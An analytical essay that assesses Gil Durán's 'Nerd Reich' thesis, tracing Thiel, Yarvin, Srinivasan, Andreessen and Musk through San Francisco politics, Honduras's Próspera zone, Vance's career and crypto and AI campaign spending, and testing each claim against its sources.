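# Gil Durán's Nerd Reich thesis on Silicon Valley, Curtis Yarvin and threats to democracy

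## Gil Durán's work and what he claims

Gil Durán is a California journalist and former press aide to Democratic politicians who writes about the politics of Silicon Valley's richest investors. He argues that a small circle of them considers democracy obsolete and wants to replace it with rule by owners, as in a company. He calls this circle the Nerd Reich, which is also the title of his newsletter and his book, published in August 2026.

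Durán puts Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, at the centre of the circle. It also includes Elon Musk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former technology chief of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Living Library's *The Nerd Reich* carries the book's promotional description, which presents these four as "modern apostles" of one ideology. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger, contributes theory rather than the money that the others provide.

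Durán, born in Tulare, California, in 1976, started at the San Jose Mercury News in 1998 and wrote for it until about 2001, when newspaper advertising dried up. He then did manual work for two years. He told Benson in *It's all AI and bots and space travel* that he was mopping floors in a West Oakland building when he met Jerry Brown, the former and future governor of California. He went on to do press and advisory work for Brown, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Kamala Harris. Durán says he spent 17 years in politics, but his biography from his publisher, Simon & Schuster, titled *Gil Durán*, gives ten. In 2018 he returned to newspapers as California opinion editor of the Sacramento Bee, and later ran the editorial page of the San Francisco Examiner.

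Durán became interested in the subject during San Francisco's recall elections of 2021 and 2022, when he saw technology investors spending heavily on the right wing of city politics. Despite his years in California campaigns, he did not understand why. His reading led him to Srinivasan's plan for new countries that begin online. He told Benson that he wrote to several editors and only one, at The New Republic, replied. That exchange led to a five-part series in 2024.

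An article on Srinivasan's ideas for San Francisco spread widely and brought Durán several days of attacks, including threats of lawsuits. Someone from the cryptocurrency world then told him in a direct message that people there had been calling these men the Nerd Reich for years. Durán found nobody using the phrase as a title, so he took it. He told the story on the American radio programme Fresh Air, in *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'*, and stressed that the comparison with the Third Reich came from the men's own peers. He has not named the sender, so the story rests on his word.

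Durán's *The Nerd Reich* (2026) went on sale in the United States on 18 August. Nine days later, Durán told subscribers in *The Nerd Reich is a New York Times Bestseller!* (2026) that the book had entered the newspaper's hardcover nonfiction list at number three.

### Five claims

Durán presents his thesis as one story. It contains at least five claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. These men hold that technology will make democracy obsolete. Their own writings can confirm or refute this.
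2. They share texts and patrons. In Durán's account Thiel passed his ideas on to Andreessen, Srinivasan and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, and paid for Yarvin's rise.
3. They tried the programme in cities, with San Francisco as the test case and new private settlements elsewhere.
4. They carried it to Washington through campaign money and appointments, above all through Vice President JD Vance.
5. Damage to democracy is the aim and not a side effect of chasing profit. When the host of Fresh Air suggested that the breaking was itself the goal, Durán answered, "Definitely."

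The fifth claim is by far the hardest to establish, because it concerns motive, and Durán tends to infer it from the first. On Fresh Air he described a cult of billionaires "who believe that in the 21st century, technology will make democracy obsolete." At a New York event six weeks later, transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, he said they "believe it is their destiny to end democracy." Durán's case requires that they expect democracy to fail, want it to fail and act to bring that about, and evidence for one of these does not establish the next.

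Durán says he built the book from what the men it covers have written and said in public, without using secret documents. His claims are therefore easy to check, and the original sources are the right place to begin. Most of the men ignored his requests for interviews. Yarvin declined one and then sent many long emails.

### The forecast of 1997

The oldest of them, *The Sovereign Individual* (Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997), predicts how computers would end the nation-state. James Dale Davidson wrote an investment newsletter, and William Rees-Mogg had edited The Times of London. They argue that the costs and rewards of violence decide what kind of government a society gets, a theory they call megapolitics. Industry needed order over large territories and could not easily move, so large states could tax it heavily, whereas information can move anywhere.

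Davidson and Rees-Mogg's argument depends on money moving beyond the control of governments. They predict that merchants will first use the internet as a catalogue, then earn profits there that governments can still tax. In the last stage, buyers will pay in "cybercurrency" and sellers will bank the proceeds beyond any state's reach. A government that conquered the bank's territory would gain nothing, because the money would already be gone. They expect taxing capacity to fall by 50 to 70 percent, after which states will have to compete for wealthy residents as shops compete for customers. They cite Switzerland, where a rich foreigner could settle under a private tax treaty for $45,000 a year, while the top 1 percent of American taxpayers paid an average of more than $125,000 in federal income tax.

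In *The Sovereign Individual*, machines that "control themselves" remove the work that people of low and middling skill used to do. To show how many people a small rise in the required skill could exclude, the book compares ability to the total of four dice. If the economy requires a score of 8, about 3 percent of people fall short; if it requires 12, nearly 24 percent do. Raising the requirement from 16 to 20 cuts the share who qualify from 34 percent to 5. The book calls these numbers purely hypothetical. The winners are a "cognitive elite", and the most successful of them are the sovereign individuals of the title.

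Durán reads the book's cybercurrency as crypto and its automation as "basically AI". The book supports the AI reading well, since it foresees digital doctors, and digital lawyers running on neural networks. The crypto reading needs qualifying. The economist Glen Weyl points out in *Sovereign Nonsense* (2022) that the book's "digital gold" is a securely encrypted claim on actual bars of metal, whereas Bitcoin has no physical asset behind it.

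Durán does not exaggerate what Davidson and Rees-Mogg say about democracy. His newsletter essay of February 2025, which China Heritage's *Contra Trump* reprints in full, quotes their prediction that mass democracy will go "the way of its fraternal twin, Communism." They do not regret this change, describe elections as popularity contests among demagogues, and advise readers on how to profit from democracy's decline.

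Durán goes further than the text on who will govern. In the same essay he writes that the book foresaw a cognitive elite "who would eventually rule the world." Davidson and Rees-Mogg do expect sovereign individuals to "redesign governments", but mainly by taking their business elsewhere. They write that they expect "entrepreneurial government" rather than dictatorship, with many jurisdictions, each holding a monopoly of force on its own territory, competing for residents. This would be bleak for anyone without money, but it differs from rule by a billionaire, which matters when Durán links the book to Yarvin. Durán also told Fresh Air that, in the book's account, the two technologies would "collapse the economy"; Davidson and Rees-Mogg predict bankruptcy for welfare states, alongside surging output in many poorer parts of the world.

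*The Sovereign Individual* has a poor forecasting record. Weyl notes that Canada, Belgium and Italy have not broken up as it predicted, and that government revenue in rich countries has hardly changed as a share of national income. The book's reception was less harsh than Durán remembers. He says critics reviewed it very poorly, but an anonymous critic at Kirkus Reviews found some of its statements penetrating and others appalling, and judged its argument original.

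When Forbes asked Thiel in 2014 which book had influenced him most, he named this book and said he had read it just before starting PayPal. He praised its approach of planning 10 or 20 years ahead. Durán goes further and says Thiel credits the book as a reason for founding PayPal, which the Forbes answer does not establish. Weyl also lists Srinivasan and, "to a lesser extent", Andreessen among the book's admirers.

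Durán told the New York audience that crypto and AI are the circle's two weapons against democracy. Thiel treats them as opposites in his preface to the 2020 edition of Davidson and Rees-Mogg's 1997 book. He writes that AI might let a central authority run a whole economy, and that the Chinese Communist Party favours it for this reason, while strong cryptography might disperse power to individuals: "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian." The pairing of the two as joint weapons is Durán's own, and it fits the 1997 book, where both technologies enrich the same elite, better than it fits Thiel's preface.

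Durán bases his claim that Srinivasan drew on *The Sovereign Individual* on similarities in wording, some more convincing than others. The phrase "history in reverse" does appear as a section heading in the book. "Voice" and "exit", the two routes by which Srinivasan would change governments, are weaker evidence. Davidson and Rees-Mogg discuss them while taking issue with the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* had made the terms common in 1970. They also use "voice" to mean ordinary politics, such as writing to a representative or standing for office, whereas in Durán's account of Srinivasan it means taking over a government with wealth and technology.

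### Thiel's escape from politics

Durán and many others criticize Thiel by quoting a sentence from his 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, published in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Thiel's idea of freedom includes freedom from "confiscatory taxes", and he complains that voters will not choose free markets. The bailouts of the financial crisis had convinced him that educating the public was "a fool's errand."

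Peter Thiel wants "an escape from politics in all its forms" and considers three places where technology might allow one. The internet makes new communities and currencies possible, though the escape may prove imaginary. Outer space is limitless but out of reach before the second half of the century. He supports seasteading, the building of permanent settlements on the ocean, as a realistic risk that falls between the other two.

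Most of the uproar was over a passage in which Thiel writes that since 1920 the growth in welfare beneficiaries and the extension of the vote to women, "two constituencies that are notoriously tough for libertarians", have turned "capitalist democracy" into an oxymoron. He responded on 1 May 2009 in Cato Unbound's *Your Suffrage Isn't in Danger. Your Other Rights Are*. He called the remark a commonplace observation about voting patterns and said it would be absurd to suggest that women would lose the vote. He wrote that he did not think "any class of people should be disenfranchised", but that he had little hope that voting would make things better. He thus withdrew any suggestion of taking away votes, but not his original complaint about voters.

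On Fresh Air, Durán said Thiel had suggested that "women and other people getting the right to vote" ended the union of freedom and democracy, at least for white men. That is broader than Thiel's essay, which mentions no group gaining the vote except women and does not mention race. Durán did tell listeners that Thiel later denied wanting to take the vote from women.

The essay only partly supports the first of the five claims. Thiel plainly thinks democracy is hostile to what he values, but he does not think technology is bound to defeat it. He warns against the belief that technology "has a momentum or will of its own" and describes "a deadly race between politics and technology" whose result is open. In 2009 he was also advising libertarians to put their energy somewhere other than politics. He has since spent $15 million on Vance's Senate campaign, so either he changed his mind about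 politics or, as Durán believes, he found a way to make it serve his original purpose.

Weyl had reached a similar conclusion to Durán's by January 2022. He observed that Thiel's money came from Facebook and from Palantir, a contractor to national governments, and that Thiel was backing nationalist candidates. In his view, a sincere believer in *The Sovereign Individual* ought to despise all of this. He found it hard to avoid concluding that the book's followers were deliberately sowing discord to hasten the collapse. Thiel may also just like the book without running his life by it, which would fit the same facts. Neither the 1997 book nor the 2009 essay is enough to show which explanation is right.

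### Rule by a chief executive

Yarvin, by contrast, proposes a form of government to replace democracy. He began blogging in 2007 as Mencius Moldbug, and his writing became the foundation of neoreaction, the online movement that rejects democracy in favour of a monarch or chief executive. In his theory, a state is a business that owns a territory, so its ownership should be made explicit and divided into shares. The shareholders would choose a chief executive with undivided authority over the territory, and could dismiss them. Residents would have no vote. He argues that the owners' interest in profit would protect residents, since a badly run country loses its inhabitants and its land loses value. He also argues that existing democracies are a sham, because universities and the press, which he calls the Cathedral, decide what voters and officials believe.

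Durán told Fresh Air that Yarvin wants to replace democracy with "a king or a dictator", and Yarvin has used such words himself. Durán's summary leaves out the shareholders, who are supposed to keep the ruler in check. The scheme's obvious weak point is how they would remove a ruler who commands the army. Yarvin proposes cryptographic locks on the weapons, but this has not persuaded many people.

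Durán relies on inference when he moves from Yarvin to his patrons. In a passage from *The Nerd Reich* quoted by Tanguay, Durán writes that Yarvin matters because he offers "a window into the souls" of men who control great wealth and power. Several links are documented: Yarvin publicly defended Thiel after the 2009 essay, the two later met, Thiel became a funder, and Andreessen helped finance Yarvin's software company. But investing in a software company is not an endorsement of monarchy. Vance's public use of Yarvin's proposal to dismiss the civil service is better evidence of influence, though only on that proposal.

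Yarvin's jokes make his writing hard to use as evidence. In 2008 he imagined a corporation taking over San Francisco and turning its unproductive residents into fuel for buses, then said he was kidding and that the goal was a humane alternative to genocide. His alternative was permanent solitary confinement in cells fitted with virtual reality. Durán sees a sincere message under thin satire and connects it with the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid. Yarvin's confinement idea is repellent, even as a provocation, but it is not a proposal about foreign aid.

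### New countries and faster machines

Srinivasan's *The Network State* (2022) is closer in spirit to Thiel's essay than to Yarvin's blog. Srinivasan defines a network state as an online community whose members share a purpose and can act together. They raise money for land in many places, link the sites through the internet and a shared cryptocurrency, and eventually win diplomatic recognition from existing countries. A founder leads, and people consent by joining. Support for this idea has included money as well as praise. According to Fresh Air, Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan have invested in related private-city projects through the fund Pronomos Capital.

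Durán gives the same basic definition of a network state as Srinivasan but applies the term more broadly. He told Fresh Air that the technology industry's alliance with Donald Trump could count as an attempt at a network state, because it uses money and influence to take over an existing government. He also applies the term to the "Freedom Cities" that Trump proposed for federal land. Neither would meet Srinivasan's definition, which calls for a new community seeking recognition from outside. Srinivasan's talk of a technology "tribe" taking control of San Francisco gives Durán's broader use some support, but that plan is separate from the network state, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

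Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he posted on his firm's website in October 2023, fits the thesis least well. In it he defends economic growth, arguing that technology and free markets are the source of nearly all material progress, that society should speed both up, and that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. The enemies he lists include many restraints on business, such as the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", but also authoritarianism. He writes that technologically strong liberal democracies safeguard liberty and peace.

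Andreessen's manifesto reflects some of the circle's shared culture. The "patron saints" he lists at the end include Nick Land, the philosopher who named the Dark Enlightenment, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who co-wrote the Fascist manifesto of 1919. The list also includes many economists and inventors with no connection to either movement. Andreessen is explicitly hostile to regulation on almost every page, but he does not state a wish to end elected government, and readers would have to infer one from the people he associates with.

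## Attempts to capture or found cities, from San Francisco to Honduras

Srinivasan has described two ways to gain power over a place: win control of an existing government through elections, or found a new settlement. Members of the circle have backed new settlements, but their role in elections in San Francisco, Durán's test case, is harder to establish.

### The San Francisco campaigns

In February 2022 San Francisco voters removed three members of the school board, each by more than two to one. The two parents who started the petition complained that the board had worked on renaming 44 schools while classrooms stayed closed during the pandemic. Many Chinese American families were also angry that the board had ended selective admission at Lowell High School. The recall campaign raised nearly $2 million, and its opponents raised less than a tenth of that. Arthur Rock, an early investor in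 Intel and Apple, gave about $400,000 to the recall campaign.

In June San Francisco voted 55 percent to 45 to recall its district attorney, Chesa Boudin, a former public defender who had promised to send fewer people to jail. His opponents had raised about $7 million and his defenders about $3 million. More than half of the opponents' money came through Neighbors for a Better San Francisco, whose donors included property companies and William Oberndorf, an investor who had long given to Republicans, so "tech-funded" is only partly accurate. David Sacks, the investor who later advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, gave to both recalls.

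Two other groups, GrowSF and TogetherSF, depended more on technology money. GrowSF publishes voter guides and campaigns against progressive members of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. TogetherSF relied on funding from the venture capitalist Michael Moritz. Garry Tan sat on GrowSF's board and runs Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. He was never the largest donor in these campaigns, but he became their best-known voice.

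Late one night in January 2024, Tan named seven of the eleven supervisors on X and told them to "die slow", borrowing from a Tupac Shakur song. He deleted the post and apologised. Several supervisors then received letters at home that cited Tan and wished them a slow death. Durán calls the post a death threat. A song lyric posted while drunk is not usually a death threat, but whoever wrote the letters took this one seriously.

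The groups got only some of the results they wanted in the November 2024 elections. Daniel Lurie, an heir to the Levi Strauss fortune who spent more than $8 million of his own money, beat the sitting mayor, London Breed. Mark Farrell, the candidate Moritz supported, came fourth. Voters also rejected TogetherSF's expensive ballot measure to cut the number of city commissions and strengthen the mayor. GrowSF did better in District 5, where the technology entrepreneur Bilal Mahmood beat Dean Preston, a democratic socialist on Tan's list. Two others on the list, Connie Chan and Myrna Melgar, kept their seats.

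In September 2025, voters in the Sunset district recalled Joel Engardio, a moderate supervisor, because he had helped turn a coastal road into a park. Technology executives had paid for much of the campaign to keep him in office. In early 2026, Tan founded Garry's List, a statewide political group in California.

### Srinivasan's plan for the Grays

Durán's most alarming evidence about San Francisco comes from a four-hour interview that Srinivasan gave to the podcast Moment of Zen in 2023. San Francisco comes up in roughly the last half hour of the first part, *Balaji Srinivasan on the Tribal Lens, America's Blunder*, according to its chapter list. Durán published long excerpts in The Nerd Reich as *Cool Gray City of Tech Authoritarians*, then a shorter account in The New Republic in April 2024, *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of "Blues"*.

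Srinivasan divides San Francisco into Grays (technology people), Blues (liberal Democrats) and Reds (Republicans). He reasons that if the mayor and supervisors share control of a $12 billion annual budget, each spends about $1 billion a year, far more cash than a technology billionaire can. He calls these officials "political billionaires" and wants Grays to take that power.

His methods start with clothing and property. Grays would wear gray shirts with company logos and nod to one another in the street. Gray landlords would link their buildings' key-card systems so that members of the tribe could open the doors. Grays would then expand from buildings to streets and neighbourhoods, welcoming Reds and keeping Blues out. They would also show films about "Blue abuses" and put up sculptures of crime victims.

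The police have a large part in the plan. Grays would hold weekly banquets for sympathetic officers. To identify them, Grays could ask officers whether they had wanted to take down the sign that Musk put on Twitter's headquarters in breach of the building code. Grays would also help officers' relatives get security jobs at technology companies, donate to police charities and pay officers who sided with the Blues to retire. Eventually, 50,000 Grays would march through the city with the police beside them and drones overhead.

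Durán calls this apartheid and "fascist-chic cosplay". Srinivasan describes political segregation and a police force chosen for its loyalties, and neither is compatible with equal citizenship. But he insists that the key-card scheme is "already legal" because it relies on private property. Durán quotes this in his newsletter but not in the magazine. Some of the interview sounds like comedy, including an "AI Flying Spaghetti Monster" in the parade.

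Durán also reads the colours as a Civil War analogy, with technology's Grays as the Confederates. A more ordinary explanation is that "Gray" came from "Grey Tribe", which the blogger Scott Alexander used in 2014 for libertarian-minded technology people who fitted neither American party. The name was common in Srinivasan's circles.

One listener who had looked forward to the episode wrote in *My reactions to Balaji on MoZ E40*, on artlu.xyz, that wearing gray shirts with patches "feels horrible".

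### The words "ethnically cleanse"

The first version of Durán's magazine article said Srinivasan was "summing up his idea for a city purged of Blues" with the words "Ethnically cleanse". It added in parentheses that, according to Srinivasan, this would stop Blues from doing the same to Grays first. Readers took the phrase as the name of his plan. On 27 April 2024, Crooks and Liars (2024), a liberal blog, referred its readers to the article for details of plans to "ethnically cleanse" the city.

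Critics objected that Srinivasan had been talking about what Blues did to him. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a correction that an X user proposed that month. The correction cites the recording at 3:19:51, where, according to the user's transcription, Srinivasan says, "What blues want is to ethnically cleanse grays out of the city." He then says that Boudin and his allies had driven him out.

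The New Republic's revised article quotes a longer passage from Srinivasan. In it, he tells Grays to take control of their neighbourhoods and push out all Blues, just as "Blues ethnically cleanse me out of San Francisco". The page ends with "This article has been updated" but does not explain what changed.

The critics were right about the quotation. In both passages Srinivasan applies the phrase to Blues, but the first version presented it as his own slogan. Their correction, though, omits the expulsion he goes on to recommend in return. He uses "just as" to connect what he says Blues did with what Grays should do. Durán's best defence is that his newsletter, written before the magazine version, quotes the sentence in context. That makes deliberate concealment unlikely, though even there he put the two words in a heading about the Grays. The magazine should have told readers what it had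 corrected. After the revision, the phrase still appeared in the title of a podcast interview with Durán released on 23 May, Tech Won't Save Us' *Tech's Plan to 'Ethnically Cleanse' San Francisco w/ Gil Duran* (2024).

### Tan, Srinivasan and the voters

Durán has good evidence that Tan admired Srinivasan's ideas. In August 2022, shortly before Y Combinator named him chief executive, Tan wrote that he believed the company was "a prototype model" for the network state. In October 2023 he appeared with Srinivasan at the first Network State Conference and, by Durán's account, described his San Francisco work as part of the movement. In April 2024 he shared Srinivasan's advice to avoid journalists and "go direct". Both men's hostility to the press is weaker evidence, because many politicians complain about local reporters.

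Durán opens his newsletter post with Srinivasan's remark that total control of the city might allow a "sovereign city of San Francisco" to "secede effectively". This is the best evidence that the Gray plan and the network state had a common goal, at least for Srinivasan. The podcast's hosts treated the two as alternatives in a follow-up episode, Moment of Zen's *Balaji's Gray Tribe, Fixing SF* (2023), where they discussed whether San Francisco could be "exited or reformed".

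The dates are evidence against the idea that the elections carried out an existing plan. Voters decided both recalls before Srinivasan published *The Network State* in July 2022, and more than a year before he described the Gray plan. He may have been attaching his own ideology to an existing campaign. Tan could also have believed in the network state while most of his allies wanted more police and faster building permits.

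The moderates attribute their success to the condition of the city. They say progressive officials neglected public safety, lowered school standards and blocked new housing, and they call their programme common sense. A New York Times profile in March 2024, which Durán considered a whitewash, accepted much of this and presented Tan as a middle-of-the-road Democrat. Voters had real grievances. Drug overdoses killed a record of more than 800 people in the city in 2023, and in March 2024 a measure urging schools to restore eighth-grade algebra passed overwhelmingly. About 80 percent of the city's voters chose Kamala Harris that November, which is hard to reconcile with an alliance of Grays and Reds.

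Money still mattered, because wealthy donors paid for the signature gathering and advertising that turned these complaints into recalls, and helped decide which complaints reached the ballot. Durán can also point to Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, who in 2025 provided about $9 million in equipment and office space for a police surveillance centre. This resembles Srinivasan's advice about befriending the police, but Larsen is a Democrat who gave heavily to Harris's presidential campaign. Crime, schools and housing explain the votes better than the network state does. Durán's evidence supports the narrower claim that one prominent leader of the campaign was attracted to an anti-democratic project and that local reporters had given it little attention.

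### Próspera

The circle's money is easier to trace in the attempts to found new places. Pronomos Capital, the fund in which Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan have invested, belongs to Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. He had earlier started the Seasteading Institute with Thiel's support. When ocean settlements proved too difficult, he turned to governments that might grant special rules for settlements on land, and Pronomos invested in a project on the Honduran island of Roatán.

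Próspera is a ZEDE, the Spanish abbreviation for a zone of employment and economic development. Honduras created the legal framework in 2013 to let these zones set their own taxes, regulations and courts. Próspera's founder, Erick Brimen, writes in *Honduras Próspera*, on his website, that the government approved the zone on 29 December 2017 and that its charter took effect the following August. The charter gives the company four of nine seats on the governing council, enough to block major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. The owners therefore hold political power, though they share it with elected members.

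The zones were unpopular, and Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) describes them as a central issue in the 2021 and 2025 presidential campaigns. Xiomara Castro won in 2021 on a promise to abolish them, and Congress repealed the law in April 2022. Próspera's investors responded by filing an arbitration claim at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that hears claims by foreign investors against states. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts the claim at $10.7 billion, nearly a third of Honduras's annual GDP.

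In September 2024 the Supreme Court went further than Congress when a majority of its judges struck down both the constitutional amendment and the law behind the zones, with effect from their origin (Sarmiento, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*). The judges held that both violated articles of the constitution that no legislature may change, including those on territory and justice.

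Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025) argues that the state invited the founders to invest, guaranteed the legal framework for 50 years and won a Supreme Court ruling in its favour in 2014. A government that breaks such promises may owe compensation even if voters wanted it to. But the 2014 ruling carries less weight than it seems to, because in 2012 Congress had dismissed four of the five constitutional judges, weeks after they struck down an earlier version of the scheme.

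Honduras changed direction again under President Nasry Asfura, who took office in January 2026. Trump had endorsed Asfura and pardoned Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president from Asfura's party under whom the zones took shape. Trump's longtime adviser Roger Stone had argued in January 2025 that a pardon could help save Próspera, but this doesn't show that Trump acted for that reason.

Honduras left ICSID in 2024. In *Gobierno de Asfura privilegia los intereses geopoliticos del gran sector privado* (2026), the Honduran research centre CESPAD calls the departure symbolic because the country remained bound by the tribunal's decisions. CESPAD expected rejoining to help Próspera and the two other zones, Orquídea and Morazán. Honduras's renewed membership took effect on 16 August 2026, according to Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026).

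On 17 July the economic development minister, Eddy Ordóñez, signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, Próspera's technical secretary. In *Próspera*, a hostile editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) writes that the agreement recognises the zone as an intermediary with international investors. Pineda also objects that Próspera plans data centres, energy and tourism projects at Satuyé, on the mainland, without consulting the Indigenous Garífuna people.

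Two months later the attorney general's office took the opposite course, filing a criminal complaint against Colindres and Alberto Hernández Franks, whom Próspera had sworn in as its own "civil prosecutor". The alleged offences were treason and usurpation of public functions (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, argued that no appointment under a void law can be valid. Próspera proposed talks the next day (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). The arbitrators planned to inspect the sites in Roatán and La Ceiba in October.

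Próspera therefore has buildings and businesses in 2026, but its legal status is uncertain. It has a residential tower, a resort and clinics that offer experimental treatments, and in July it agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, calls the special zones "legally void", and Próspera itself warns that anyone relying on its legal stability accepts "all risks of loss".

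Próspera only partly fits Srinivasan's definition of a network state. It has a founder, land and online members, but it began with a government's permission and does not seek recognition as a country. It describes itself as a subdivision of Honduras, "similar to a municipality". It has a legal interest in that description, however, and Pineda calls it a small enclave state. Próspera is still the best case for Durán's wider argument. Investors with ties to Thiel and Andreessen gained public powers, voters elected a government to take those powers back, and the company responded with a claim large enough to threaten the country's finances.

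### Praxis, California Forever and Freedom Cities

Praxis comes closest to Srinivasan's definition but has made the least physical progress. Dryden Brown co-founded it in 2019 as an online community that planned to build a city later. Its early backers included Pronomos and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, and in 2024 it announced a further $525 million in financing, conditional on meeting certain milestones. That year Brown said he had gone to Greenland to try to buy it, but it was not for sale. He later proposed a city near a space base in California. By the end of 2025 Praxis had members and money but no territory, and no country had recognised it.

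Unlike Praxis, California Forever has land. Jan Sramek, a former Goldman Sachs trader, and his investors secretly spent about $900 million on more than 60,000 acres of Solano County, north-east of San Francisco. In July 2024, after local opposition, they withdrew a ballot measure to permit a new city there. They then sought to have neighbouring Suisun City annex much of the land, and were still waiting for approval at the end of 2025.

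Durán calls California Forever a "tech colony" and links it to the network state. Its investors include Andreessen and Moritz, but also Reid Hoffman and Laurene Powell Jobs, two of the Democratic Party's most prominent donors. Residents would vote in ordinary elections and live under California law. The company bought land in secret, which gave local people good reason to distrust it, but it proposes a very large property development and claims no sovereignty.

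Trump proposed "Freedom Cities" in March 2023, promising a competition to charter up to ten new cities on undeveloped federal land. In 2025 the Freedom Cities Coalition lobbied officials in Washington for a law to create them, and Próspera's chief of staff, Trey Goff, was among its advocates. The coalition wanted exemptions from federal rules, such as those on drug trials and nuclear reactors. Congress had authorised no such city by the end of that year. Freedom Cities fall outside Srinivasan's definition, but people from Próspera sought similar privileges inside the United States through the lobbying.

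## From Yarvin's blog to the federal government

While lobbyists asked Washington for Freedom Cities, Durán argued that the circle's ideas had already reached the federal government. When the host of Fresh Air asked him how a blogger's idea becomes federal policy, he answered, "Through the Silicon Valley donors." In his account, Yarvin wrote the plan, Thiel and his friends spread it, and Vance took it to the White House. Musk then put it into practice in 2025 as head of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal jobs and spending.

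### Yarvin's ties to the circle

*Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*, by Jamison and Dwoskin (Washington Post, May 2025), examines these relationships. The table draws on that article and on Yarvin's interviews.

| | Contact with Yarvin | Stated agreement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Hosted him on election night in 2016, by Yarvin's account | Called him an interesting thinker | His firm put $250,000 into Yarvin's company, Tlon |
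| Andreessen | Calls him a friend | Has cited his ideas | His firm invested in Tlon; he helped recruit DOGE staff |
| Vance | Met him through Thiel before entering politics | Cited him in 2021 when proposing to fire civil servants | Vice president in the government that made the cuts |
| Musk | None before May 2025, by Yarvin's account | None known | Led DOGE |
| Sacks | None known | None known | Advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency |

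The most striking evidence about Thiel comes from Yarvin, who told the right-wing provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos in emails later published by BuzzFeed News that he had been "coaching Thiel" and that Thiel was "fully enlightened". This may be true, but someone might also say it to impress a friend. The $250,000 is a small sum for a venture capital firm and gives little support to Durán's claim that Thiel paid for Yarvin's rise.

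Vance is the strongest link between Yarvin and the federal government. On a podcast in 2021 he named Yarvin, then said that Trump, if he returned to office, should fire "every civil servant in the administrative state" and "replace them with our people." He said that if the courts objected, Trump should dare the chief justice to enforce the ruling. Blake Masters, another Thiel employee who ran for the Senate, also cited Yarvin's slogan RAGE ("Retire All Government Employees") during his campaign. Yarvin says reports of his friendship with Vance are "definitely overstated".

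The evidence of Yarvin's influence is weakest for Musk, who matters most to Durán's argument. Yarvin said in 2025 that the two had never met and told a group of critics, "I don't see him thinking like me." The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Musk had consulted Yarvin about starting a political party, but by then Musk had left DOGE. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, summarised Durán as saying that Musk, Sacks and Thiel were following a playbook. The evidence that Sacks was following it is his friendship with the other two.

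### Thiel's money and Vance's career

Vance met Thiel in 2011, when Thiel gave a talk at Yale Law School. Vance went to work for a venture fund Thiel had co-founded, and later started his own with money from Thiel and Andreessen. Thiel then put $15 million into Vance's 2022 Senate race in Ohio, which Durán calls the most any individual had ever spent to elect one senator. Durán credits Thiel with making peace between Vance and Trump, whom Vance had once compared to Hitler.

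Vance would probably not have won his Senate seat in 2022 without Thiel, but Trump and allies of Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, also helped him. He was trailing in the Republican primary until Trump endorsed him that April. A committee allied with McConnell then spent more than $30 million on his general election, about twice what Thiel had spent. Thiel gave no money to Trump's 2024 campaign. Durán told Fresh Air that Vance's relationship with Thiel showed Thiel "completely shifting Vance's political identity", but an ambitious Republican in Ohio had good reason to make up with Trump even without Thiel's influence.

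The programme's host said that 16 of Thiel's people work in the administration, though any such total depends on what counts as a tie to him. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, was once Thiel's chief of staff. Jim O'Neill, who became deputy health secretary in 2025, had helped run Thiel's foundation, and Ken Howery, the ambassador to Denmark, co-founded PayPal and Thiel's venture firm with him. These appointments give Thiel access to the government, but they do not show that the appointees want a monarchy.

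### Crypto and AI money

The industries' election spending is much larger than Thiel's. Fairshake, a group of political committees funded by Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen's firm, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. About $40 million of that went towards defeating Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee. Fairshake entered the 2026 midterm campaign with $193 million. Leading the Future, a similar group for AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

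Both groups support Democrats as well as Republicans, provided the candidates favour light regulation. An industry that wants friendly laws would do this without any plan to end elections. AI companies also disagree with one another. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Durán still has a point about scale, because a few companies can now spend enough to frighten legislators their executives have never met.

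Durán told Fresh Air that crypto is the way to understand Trump's relationship with Silicon Valley. Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021, but three days before his second inauguration he launched a coin bearing his name. Durán says he returned to the White House a "crypto billionaire", which was true on paper at the coin's market price. Trump's family also has a large stake in World Liberty Financial, a crypto company, and his financial disclosure for 2024 listed about $57 million from its token sales. Reuters estimated the family's income from selling crypto assets in the first half of 2025 at about $800 million.

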